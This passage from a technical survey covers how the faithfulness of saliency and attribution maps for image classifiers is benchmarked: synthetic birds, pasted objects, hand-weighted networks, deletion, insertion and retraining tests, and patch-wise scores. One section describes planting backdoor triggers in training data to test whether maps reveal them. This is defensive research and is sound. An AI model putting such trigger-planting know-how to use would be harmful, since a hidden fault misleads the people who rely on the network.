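BagNet, which ranked first, classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, so its patch scores serve as the map. Hesse and colleagues suggest that it did well because a map suits a network built this way. Chefer LRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. It passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the inputs. Retraining the networks changed the mean score by up to 0.039, so the order of the three combinations just below BagNet means little.

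Among the methods that work on any network, Integrated Gradients had the best average. Grad-CAM scored 0.86 on VGG16 but 0.66 on ViT-B/16, where its contrastivity was no better than chance. Grad-CAM had ranked first on that architecture under COSE, which does not measure whether a map marks the right parts.

Correctness was the weak point throughout. The best score, 0.79, corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.58, and Integrated Gradients' score of 0.59 on ResNet-50 corresponds to 0.18. ProtoPNet, a network that classifies images by comparing patches of them with stored training patches called prototypes, ranked the parts in an order closer to the reverse of the correct one. The test may account for some of the low scores, because removing one part at a time treats the network as if it handled each part separately. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species, removing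 either one may barely lower the logit, even though the network uses both.

LIME has a low mean score in the published results, about 0.30, only because Hesse and colleagues entered zeros for correctness and contrastivity. In this experiment, LIME just labelled regions as important or unimportant, so there was no ranking to test. Its completeness, between 0.86 and 0.91, was similar to that of Integrated Gradients.

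Part outlines also make it possible to check explanations that aren't maps. Of 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet matched to a prototype, only 510 touched the same part as the prototype, and about a quarter of the patches touched no part of the bird. Hesse and colleagues also tested Goyal's counterfactual method, which swaps regions between images. For pairs of birds that differed in about four parts, an average of nearly three swaps joined mismatched regions, such as an eye and a neck.

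Researchers still use the benchmark. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that builds maps out of named concepts such as "yellow beak". On the published ResNet-50, it scored 0.78 for completeness, 0.64 for correctness and 0.92 for contrastivity, ahead of the five methods it was compared with. The comparison left out Integrated Gradients, which had a mean score of 0.81 on ResNet-50 in 2023, against 0.78 for ConEx. The researchers also gave ConEx the five bird parts as its concepts, a considerable advantage in a test that scores those same parts.

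*ProtoQuant* (2026) reports the best FunnyBirds results among the prototype networks it compares, and *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses that dataset's part outlines to check whether a prototype consistently matches the same part. *FunnyNodules* (2025) offers a customisable medical dataset for scoring correctness and contrastivity.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used images closer to real photographs. They built their benchmark, BAM, by pasting cut-out objects such as dogs and backpacks onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Pairing each of ten kinds of object with each of ten kinds of scene gave 100,000 images. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

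They then checked what the two networks had learned. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the same as guessing, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. With the scenes painted grey, the object network scored 93.1% and the scene network 9.8%. So the dog matters far more to the object network, although nobody knows exactly how much it matters to either. BAM therefore relies on comparisons:

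- Model contrast is the average attribution on the object in the object network's map, minus the same average in the scene network's map.
- Input dependence is the share of images in which the scene network's map gives the pasted object less attribution than the piece of scene it covers. Random regions score about 50%.
- Input independence is the share of images in which a region's attribution changes by less than 10% when software adds a dog there, after adjusting the dog's pixels so that the logits stay almost the same.

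Higher is better for all three scores. Grad-CAM did well on each. The plain gradient did well on both input scores but had low model contrast. Guided Backprop outlined the dog almost regardless of how much the dog mattered. In over 80% of the images, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave much more attribution to the adjusted dog than to the original scene.

That figure may make some methods look worse than they are, because Yang and Kim kept only the positive values in each map. Integrated Gradients could give the dog positive and negative values that cancel out, which would be correct for an object with no net effect. Without the negative values, the dog would look important.

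Yang and Kim also tried to vary the importance of the dog by degrees. They trained ten more scene networks, pasting dogs into one type of scene for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. The more types of scene contain dogs, the less a dog helps to identify a bamboo forest, until it is useless when dogs appear in all ten. When they removed the dog from the bamboo forest images, accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points if dogs had appeared in six or fewer types of scene, and hardly changed if they had appeared in seven or more. The dog's importance therefore dropped in one step instead of gradually. Grad-CAM followed this pattern more closely than any other map. TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept and produces no map, followed it even more closely.

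### Networks with hand-set weights

Yang and Kim had to check what their networks had learned because the design of a dataset does not determine what a network learns from it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed this in *AttributionLab* by training a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to count towards the answer. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images using only the objects at the edge. A test that required the map to mark the centre as well would have penalised a map that faithfully marked only the edge.

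Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by not training the network at all. They set every weight by hand in a network with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, whose task is to name the most common colour among the patches in an image. For each target colour, one group of units outputs 1 if a pixel's red value matches exactly and 0 otherwise, and two more groups do the same for green and blue. The network combines them as

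C = ReLU(red match + green match + blue match − 2),

which is 1 only when all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels, and the count for each colour is its logit. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore matters equally, and the background does not matter at all.

Zhang and colleagues scored each map by its F1 score, which is high only if most of the attribution falls on the coloured patches and covers them well. A method passed if it scored at least 0.5. Integrated Gradients failed with its usual black baseline but passed with the true background colour, a nearly black grey. With the black baseline, background pixels can receive attribution because they differ slightly from it. Occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in output, also passed only with the true background colour. LIME's result depended on how software divided the image into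 regions. DeepSHAP, which is meant to find evidence both for and against a class, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Grad-CAM passed when they counted only positive evidence and blurred the right answer to match its coarse maps.

Zhang and colleagues also used the same network to check other tests. They ranked the methods by insertion and compared that ranking with the true one, which gave a rank correlation of 0.42. When they rewired the network to react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, the correlation fell to 0.02. The correlation for deletion fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

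However, each detector in the hand-built network responds to one exact shade, whereas trained networks usually respond more gradually. A gradient method could therefore fail here for a reason that rarely arises in other networks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. They treat a failure as proof that a method is unfaithful on at least one network, but they do not treat a pass as proof of anything.

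### Planted triggers

Another way to know the right answer is to plant a fault in an ordinary network. The experimenter adds a small patch, called a trigger, to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained network classifies normal photographs much as it otherwise would, but predicts the chosen class when the patch is present. A map for that prediction should highlight the patch.

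Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested seven attribution methods on 36 such networks. They drew a box around the region each map highlighted and measured the box's overlap with the trigger. They also replaced the pixels inside the box with the original ones and checked whether the correct label came back. Six of the methods failed to highlight the whole trigger, and no method was best on every network. LIME restored the correct label most often, but a large enough box will always restore it. On one VGG16 network, LIME restored the label every time with an overlap score of only 0.18 out of 1, probably because its boxes were much bigger than the trigger.

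In one example, a map marked nearly the whole trigger, but the few pixels it missed were still enough to produce the wrong label. If a corner of the patch is enough to cause the wrong label, a faithful map might mark only that corner, and a test that treats the whole patch as the right answer would give that map a lower score.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, ran a similar test on 16 methods, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. One of their triggers, a smiley emoji, made the ResNet-50 label almost any picture a bullfrog. They correlated each method's map with the outline of the trigger, then did the same for the output of an edge detector, which does not use the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though several other methods did slightly better than it on average.

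Stephen Casper, the lead researcher, has criticised saliency maps more broadly. When Casper scored the maps by their average pixel difference from the right answer, nearly all the methods usually did worse than a blank map. Casper considers a blank or random map easy to beat, since highlighting only one pixel of the trigger would beat the blank one. But a useful map can do worse than a blank one. A trigger of 64 by 64 pixels covers 8% of a 224-by-224 image, so a blank map has an average error of 0.08. A map that marked the trigger perfectly but gave every other pixel a value of 0.1 would have an error of 0.09, although a viewer would spot the trigger at once.

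Casper's more serious objection is that saliency adds little to testing the network directly. A saliency map can only explain an existing image, so it can't help an engineer who has no pictures that trigger the fault. If the engineer does have a folder of pictures that the network wrongly calls bullfrogs, they could notice without a map that all of them contain a smiley, cover it up and run the network again. This is a strong argument against using saliency to search for unknown faults. It is weaker when the shared feature is hard to spot, because a map can suggest what to cover first. Saliency and direct testing also overlap, since occlusion, the one method that did consistently well, works by covering parts of the picture and rerunning the network.

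A trigger test can still rule out a method, even if the test is easy to pass. Yang and Kim argued this for BAM, reasoning that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Casper and colleagues, however, doubt that failing their benchmark is strong evidence that a tool has no value. A fair compromise is to reject a method for a particular use if it misses a trigger that clearly controls the prediction, but not if it marks only part of the patch.

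### From planted features to photographs

An explanation method that finds planted features may not find the features a network learns from natural photographs. Triggers tend to create unusually strong links between a feature and a class, so they may be much easier to find than ordinary faults. The cartoon birds have separate, clearly outlined parts, but a real finch's colour, shape and surroundings vary together, and a network may use any mixture of them.

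Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic birds, with textured parts and photographs as backgrounds, and their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This partly eases the worry that the original images are too unrealistic. But for nearly all the networks they tested, removing a background object almost never lowered the logit by 5% or more. FunnyBirds therefore provides little evidence about networks that rely on the background, such as the one that recognises finches by their lichen, and those are the networks for which people most need a faithful map. Hesse and colleagues recommend testing on natural images as well, and a later score, in-domain single deletion, applies part removal to photographs.

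Measuring what each network has learned also helps. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) trained networks to name an object's shape in scenes where the wall colour usually indicated the shape. The link between colour and shape was then reversed in the test images, so a network's loss of accuracy showed how much it depended on the wall. The DECAF method estimates this reliance by gradually revealing an image and an edited copy. Across 52 saved copies of the networks, its estimates had a correlation of 0.936 with the measured dependence. In a separate experiment on tabular data, some models meant to reverse an effect had learned to suppress it instead, so a test based on the intended design would have marked the correct explanation as wrong.

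## Removing what the explanation marks and watching the prediction

An ordinary photograph has no planted trigger to check a map against, so the deletion and insertion tests use the network's own output instead.

### From pixel flipping to RISE

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the idea as pixel flipping in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the paper that also introduced LRP. They worked with handwritten digits, where nearly every pixel is black or white and so has an opposite value. Colour pixels have no obvious opposite, so Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, replaced whole regions of colour photographs with random values. On three large photograph collections, LRP, which all five researchers had helped to invent, beat the plain gradient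 and an older method called deconvolution.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, popularised the current versions. Deletion works like this:

1. Run the network on the photograph and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value, run the network again and record the new probability.
3. Repeat with the next pixels in the ranking until none are left.
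4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order that deletion removes them. A good map has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

Suppose a finch photograph has four patches: lichen, head, wing and sky. The network gives "finch" a probability of 0.10 when all four are blank. The lichen adds 0.60, the head and the wing add 0.10 each, and the sky adds nothing. Map A ranks the patches by how much they add, while map B ranks the head and the wing first.

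| Patches removed | Map A: lichen, head, wing, sky | Map B: head, wing, lichen, sky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Area under the curve | 0.275 | 0.525 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area for map A is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05), with the first and last values halved. If insertion starts from the same blank picture, the areas are 0.725 for A and 0.475 for B. Map A scores better than map B on both tests, although it is the less plausible map.

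Petsiuk and colleagues used different fills for the insertion and deletion tests. In insertion, a region restored to a plain canvas has sharp edges, and an oval one might lead the network to predict "balloon". A blurred canvas makes this less likely, and it also raised every method's insertion score. Blurring does not work well for deletion, because a good network can usually fill in the missing detail of a small region from its surroundings.

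On ImageNet with ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. Its insertion area was 0.727, against 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. But RISE had an advantage, because its masking procedure is nearly the same as the one the two tests use.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper maps do better on deletion, while more spread-out maps do better on insertion. The paper, whose own method did best on deletion, recommends that test because its first steps stay close to the real photograph, whereas insertion from a black canvas starts far from it. Researchers still report areas of this kind. For example, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) used them in *FRInGe* to test a new variant of Integrated Gradients on six ImageNet networks.

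### Pictures with holes

The four-patch example assumes that blanking a patch only removes information. Suppose instead that the network was never trained on photographs with grey squares, and that any such square makes it predict "jigsaw puzzle". The finch probability then drops to 0.10 at the first step, whichever patch is blanked first. Map A, map B and a map that ranks the sky first all get an area of 0.20, which is better than the correct map got before.

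Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs therefore remained, and the first network failed mainly because the pictures were unfamiliar.

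This can make a useless map look good. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) tested 14 attribution methods and two control maps, one of random numbers and one from an edge detector, using five convolutional networks on each of three datasets. The random map had an average deletion area of 0.302, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.310. The random map should have come last in all 15 combinations of network and dataset, but it came last in only two under deletion, 11 under insertion from black and 12 under insertion from a blurred image.

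*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also used a random map as a control and attributed the fall in output to both the loss of information and the isolation of the remaining pixels. A more natural fill helps only partly. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) used a simple inpainting algorithm, which estimates missing pixels from the rest of the picture. Integrated Gradients still produced by far the steepest early fall, then its curve levelled off. The paper treats that early fall as an adversarial effect, in which scattered changes fool the network without removing much of the object.

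### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues trained networks on damaged images so that the damaged test images would resemble the training data. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks on the modified training images. The further the new networks' accuracy falls, the better the map's score.

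The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class, and a ranking that put the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though only useless features had been removed. When the model was retrained, accuracy did not fall until all the useless features, 75% of the total, were gone and useful ones began to be removed.

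The main experiment covered ImageNet, Birdsnap (birds) and Food-101 (dishes), with 18 ways of ranking pixels and five networks for each altered dataset. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad all did worse than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad was often worse than the single maps it averaged. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

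But ROAR tests a different network from the one that the map explains. For the network that recognises finches by their lichen, a faithful map marks the lichen. The experimenter removes the lichen from every photograph and trains a new network, which learns the beak and wing bars instead. Its accuracy barely drops, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged the problem of redundant features, and argued that testing several levels of removal would reveal it because accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant feature is gone. Such a drop would show that the lichen and the bird carry the same information, but not which of them the original network used.

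### Information in the shape of the hole

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the holes. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, the experimenter removes it, and the retrained network can get the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the map appears to have missed the important pixels.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the masks alone, which show only whether each pixel was removed or kept. With masks from the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

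Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the picture after filling. The mutual information I(x′; C) is the amount that the picture reveals about the class, and it limits the accuracy of any retrained network. Rong and colleagues split it into three parts:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The first part is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would still add once the picture is known. If the holes are plainly visible, the picture already reveals the mask, so the third part is zero and can't cancel the information leaked by the mask's shape.

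The remedy is to make the removed pixels hard to detect. Noisy linear imputation replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

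Rong and colleagues checked the effect by removing pixels in two orders. A good map makes accuracy drop fast when the most important pixels go first and slowly when the least important go first. With a constant fill and retraining, the two orders gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01. The smoothed Integrated Gradients map was the best of four related maps in one order and the worst in the other. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61.

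The new fill also made retraining nearly unnecessary. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining and named the result ROAD (RemOve And Debias). Scoring one method took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. ROAD also removes ROAR's basic mismatch, because it tests the same network that the map explains.

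### The advantage of blurry maps

Agreement between the two orders does not make a ranking correct, and ROAR and ROAD share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two removals that ignore the network. One deletes random pixels and the other deletes a random rectangle of the same total area. On the CUB-200 birds, with half of each picture gone, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy with random pixels deleted and 28.2% with a rectangle deleted. With 90% gone, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. By ROAR's standard, the random rectangle is therefore a far better explanation than the random pixels. Accuracy falls further with the rectangle because one large hole can cover the bird completely, whereas scattered holes leave enough of every part to recognise it.

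Song and colleagues then blurred real maps slightly before scoring them, and the scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. A blur filter works only on the map, so it can't add any information about what the network used.

Their proof that a score can improve while this information disappears uses two pixels. Each pixel is black or white at random, and the class is the value of the first. Half of the maps mark the first pixel and half mark the second, depending on which one the network relies on. Removing the marked pixel therefore destroys the class information only half the time. If every map instead marks the first pixel, the maps contain no information about the network, but removal destroys the class information every time, so the ROAR score is better.

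The blurring result has another possible explanation besides the bias. A noisy map may contain the right regions but rank their pixels erratically, and blurring can make the ranking more useful without adding information. This doesn't explain the random rectangle's result. The bias may also have helped SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad win the original ROAR experiment, where Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed more scattered pixels. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's smoothness alongside its score. In-domain single deletion avoids large holes by removing one patch of the picture at a time and using a network fine-tuned on pictures with a patch missing.

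### Small changes in place of removal

Another way to avoid holes is to change the pixels so slightly that the picture still looks normal. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *c-Eval*, keep the pixels in the explanation fixed and search for the smallest change to the rest of the picture that alters the prediction. If e is the set of marked pixels,

c(e) = min ‖δ‖, where x + δ gets a different class and δ is zero on e.

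A large value is good because it means the prediction is hard to change while the marked pixels stay intact. Marking more pixels always makes the prediction harder to change, so only explanations of equal size are comparable. Vu and colleagues usually took the top 10% of the pixels.

c-Eval measures how strongly the output would respond to a change in a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed. For example, suppose a linear network has two pixels with weights 3 and 4, and its output is 10 above the point where the class changes. With both pixels free, the smallest change that reaches this point has length 10/5, or 2. With the weight-4 pixel fixed, the length is 10/3, or 3.3, and with the weight-3 pixel fixed, it is 10/4, or 2.5. c-Eval therefore rates the weight-4 pixel as the better explanation, even if that pixel is black, with a value of zero, and so contributes nothing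 to the output.

In the paper's example photograph of a Bernese mountain dog, LIME's explanation scored 0.6297 and a plain square in the middle scored 0.6154. The gap is only 2%, though Vu and colleagues took it as a sign that the metric works. The search finds a small change but not necessarily the smallest one, so the search itself could have produced a gap of that size. Running LIME with more samples, which should improve its explanations, did raise their scores, and this is better evidence for the metric. On handwritten digits, the scores from an ordinary network also correlated strongly with those from two networks trained to resist such small changes.

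Nieradzik and colleagues used a test closer to insertion. They raised or lowered every pixel by 1 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, in whichever direction increased the network's error. They then restored the original pixels in the order given by the map and measured the area under the probability curve, where a larger area is better. The altered picture looks the same as the original, and the curves are much steadier. The probability rose or stayed level in 97% of steps, while in the older tests it moved in the expected direction in only about two thirds.

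The random map came last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations. Rankings from different combinations also agreed slightly better than before, with an average Kendall correlation (another measure of agreement between orderings) of 0.47, against 0.43 for insertion from a blurred image and 0.24 for deletion. SmoothGrad came first with an area of 0.562, the plain gradient second with 0.544, and Grad-CAM well behind with 0.477.

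Nieradzik and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad is the best method available, but their test favours gradient methods by design. For a change this small, the increase in error is roughly

(1/255) × Σ |gᵢ|,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the error at pixel i. The probability therefore recovers fastest if the pixels with the largest gradients come first, and that is almost exactly the order a plain gradient map gives. The test also has the weakness that led Sundararajan and colleagues to Integrated Gradients: it misses features whose effect has levelled off.

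### Painting in another class

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, replace the removed region with realistic image content. If the network's top prediction is "finch" and its second is "sparrow", they mask the patches ranked highest by the explanation map for "finch" and have Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, repaint them with the prompt "sparrow". They repeat this with several mask sizes, from 10% to 50% of the image. With larger masks, Stable Diffusion often just adds a second object.

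If the network still doesn't answer "sparrow", the map scores zero for that step, so a change to an unrelated class, such as "jigsaw puzzle", no longer counts as a success. If it does answer "sparrow", the score is a weight between 0 and 1, meant to confirm that the repainting caused the new answer. To get the weight, Cohen and colleagues compute a sparrow map for the repainted picture and take its highest-ranked pixels. The weight is the share of these pixels that lie in the repainted area or already ranked highly for "sparrow" in the original.

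The experiments used ResNet-50, VGG and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, and an AlexNet that distinguishes cats from dogs. Cohen and colleagues measured how well each kind of removal separated real maps from a random one. They scaled the scores to a common range and took the distance between the methods' average score and the random map's score.

| Removal | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
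| Pixel deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Repainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Repainting gave the largest distance on the three convolutional networks, while blurring did about as well on the transformer. But a large distance guarantees little. Song's rectangle, which contains no information about the network, also beat random pixels by a wide margin. Repainting may favour compact maps for a similar reason, since a single large hole leaves room to paint most of a sparrow. A random block would have been a stricter control. The weight also depends on the attribution method under test, so the method influences its own score.

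Cohen and colleagues also collected 656 responses from 22 people. For images where repainting and an older test ranked different methods higher, participants saw both maps and chose the one that better fitted the picture and the prediction. They overwhelmingly chose the map from the method that repainting ranked higher. This is evidence that people find those maps plausible, but it doesn't show that the maps are faithful to the network.

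The metric is slow, and it covers only classes that Stable Diffusion can generate well enough for the network to recognise, which left 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for ResNet-50 and VGG. Classes for similar species are among the most likely to be excluded.

On the convolutional networks, the repainting test ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers, above SmoothGrad. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had led the older tests because changing the scattered pixels it marks pushed pictures out of distribution. A year earlier, Nieradzik and colleagues had ranked SmoothGrad first with a test that was also meant to solve the out-of-distribution problem. Their test scores explanations by the response to tiny changes in single pixels, while the repainting test uses the effect of repainting whole patches, so solving the out-of-distribution problem does not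 lead to a single ranking.

### Four kinds of removal on breast MRI scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, published in September 2026, shows how much the fill can matter in a medical setting. It tested a transformer that classifies three-dimensional scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The deletion test used three replacement values: "black" and "white", both far outside the range of real scans, and the lowest intensity in each scan. A fourth version, attention masking, needs no fill because it leaves the chosen patches out of the transformer's calculation.

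The table gives deletion areas for a random map and four of the methods, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients. The other two combine gradients with attention, the weights that control how much information patches exchange.

| Map | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
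| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, the random map did about as well as the real ones and slightly better than HiResCAM, but with attention masking it was clearly the worst. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the first two places in every column, and the gaps between them were well within the margin of error. The fill mostly affected whether the test could tell a good map from a random one, which is a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the fill. Attention masking separated good maps from random ones best, but it works only on transformers, and missing patches may still be out of distribution for a network trained on complete scans.

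The choice of class affected the order more. Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each class, whereas a plain attention map is the same for all of them. To compare them, the researchers averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that evidence for and against would not cancel out. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random map's 0.512. The last layer's attention map scored 0.407, which was worse than ordinary Grad-CAM but better than the averaged version. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from explaining a specific class, which is useful to a doctor who wants to know why the network answered "malignant".

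The paper also lists patch size and the choice between tracking the predicted class and the true class as factors that can affect a score, but its experiments varied neither. The choice of class could matter a good deal here, since the network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

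## Making scores comparable between networks

A hospital choosing between two equally accurate networks might prefer the one with the more faithful saliency maps. Most of the scores described so far can rank attribution methods on a single network, but they can't show which network has the more faithful maps, because scores from two networks may differ for reasons unrelated to the maps.

### How confidence changes a deletion score

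The area under a deletion curve depends on how confident the network is. Suppose a network has only two classes, finch and sparrow, and a photograph is cut into four patches. The finch logit starts 4 above the sparrow logit, which stays fixed. Removing the head lowers the finch logit by 3.0, the wing by 2.0 and the lichen by 0.5, while removing the sky raises it by 0.1. These effects are additive. A saliency map gives the head 0.4, the wing 0.5, the lichen 0.1 and the sky 0.0, so the deletion test removes the wing first. The area under the finch probability curve is 0.48.

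Making a network more confident can raise or lower the score. If every logit in the example is doubled, the network still gives the same answer for every picture and the map still ranks the patches in the same order, but the area falls to 0.42, which looks like a better explanation. If the finch logit had started 6 ahead instead of 4, doubling would have raised the area from 0.79 to 0.87.

Temperature scaling, a standard way to calibrate a network, multiplies all the logits by a constant to make the network's probabilities match how often it is right. It never changes the predicted class. *Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) compared deletion areas before and after calibration. Dirichlet calibration changed the areas more than temperature scaling did, which the paper attributes to its ability to change the predicted class. The finch example shows that the area can improve while the map's ranking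 stays the same, so a better area is not enough to support the paper's claim that calibration improves faithfulness. The paper also measures each curve relative to the network's initial confidence, but this hardly helps in the finch example, where the two areas become 0.49 and 0.42.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) rescales the average curve so that its highest point is 1 and its lowest is 0 before computing the area under it. With a lead of 4, this makes the areas in the example nearly equal (0.37 before doubling, 0.39 after). With a lead of 6, they still differ (0.44 and 0.53), because rescaling corrects the height of a curve but not its shape.

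Another option is to compare only cases with the same starting confidence. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) does this for a pedestrian detector's maps on two sets of images, sorting detections into bins by the strength of the detector's initial response. The paper also divides the score by that response, but uses the result only as a diagnostic because it becomes unstable when the detector has difficulty finding the pedestrian again. Matching would also work for two networks, although networks that start equally confident can still lose confidence at different rates.

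The distortion can be large enough to reverse a result. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, studied detectors that estimate the probability that a face image is fake, using fakes from 20 generators. Where a detector worked well, its scores were close to 1, and deletion curves ranked the generators in the opposite order to every other measure. Biswas then divided each image into 64 patches, removed them one at a time, and correlated Grad-CAM's ranking of the patches with their ranking by how much the fake probability changed. By this measure, the Grad-CAM maps were more faithful on the generators whose fakes the detector recognised better (r = 0.94).

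### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, had already built a similar score for comparing networks, the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS). They are also the team behind FunnyBirds, and IDSDS applies the same idea of removing one part at a time to real photographs:

1. Divide the photograph into 16 equal patches.
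2. Replace one patch with a flat fill, record how far the logit of the target class falls, and put the patch back. Repeat for every patch.
3. Add up the saliency map's values inside each patch.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the 16 falls and the 16 sums, and average the result over all the images.

In symbols, if f is the target logit, x the image, xₘ the image without patch m, and aₘ the sum of the map's values in that patch,

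IDSDS = average over images of r(aₘ, f(x) − f(xₘ)),

where r is the rank correlation across the patches.

In the finch example, the falls are 3.0, 2.0, 0.5 and −0.1, and the sums are 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.0. The map has the head and the wing the wrong way round, so two patches are each one rank out, and

r = 1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8.

Doubling every logit turns the falls into 6.0, 4.0, 1.0 and −0.2. Their order is the same, so the score is still 0.8.

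Hesse and colleagues first fine-tune a network (train it a little further) to keep it from reacting to the blank square itself. They use ImageNet photographs, half of which have one random patch missing. The proportion is the same in the test, which compares a complete picture with one damaged copy at a time.

The missing patch is placed at random, so its position can't leak the class the way the holes in ROAR can. The same fine-tuned network also works for every attribution method.

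### Results for attribution methods

Hesse and colleagues tested 23 attribution methods on ImageNet. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-50, along with results from the same test without fine-tuning and from an ordinary deletion test that removes patches cumulatively. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | IDSDS | Without fine-tuning | Cumulative deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
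| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.213 | 0.319 | 0.528 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline, signs removed | 0.125 | 0.209 | 0.273 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

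Among the methods that work on any network, the best was a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from an image of random values. It reached only 0.255, so even its maps ranked the patches poorly. It beat the version that starts from zeros, even though the test also fills the missing patches with zeros.

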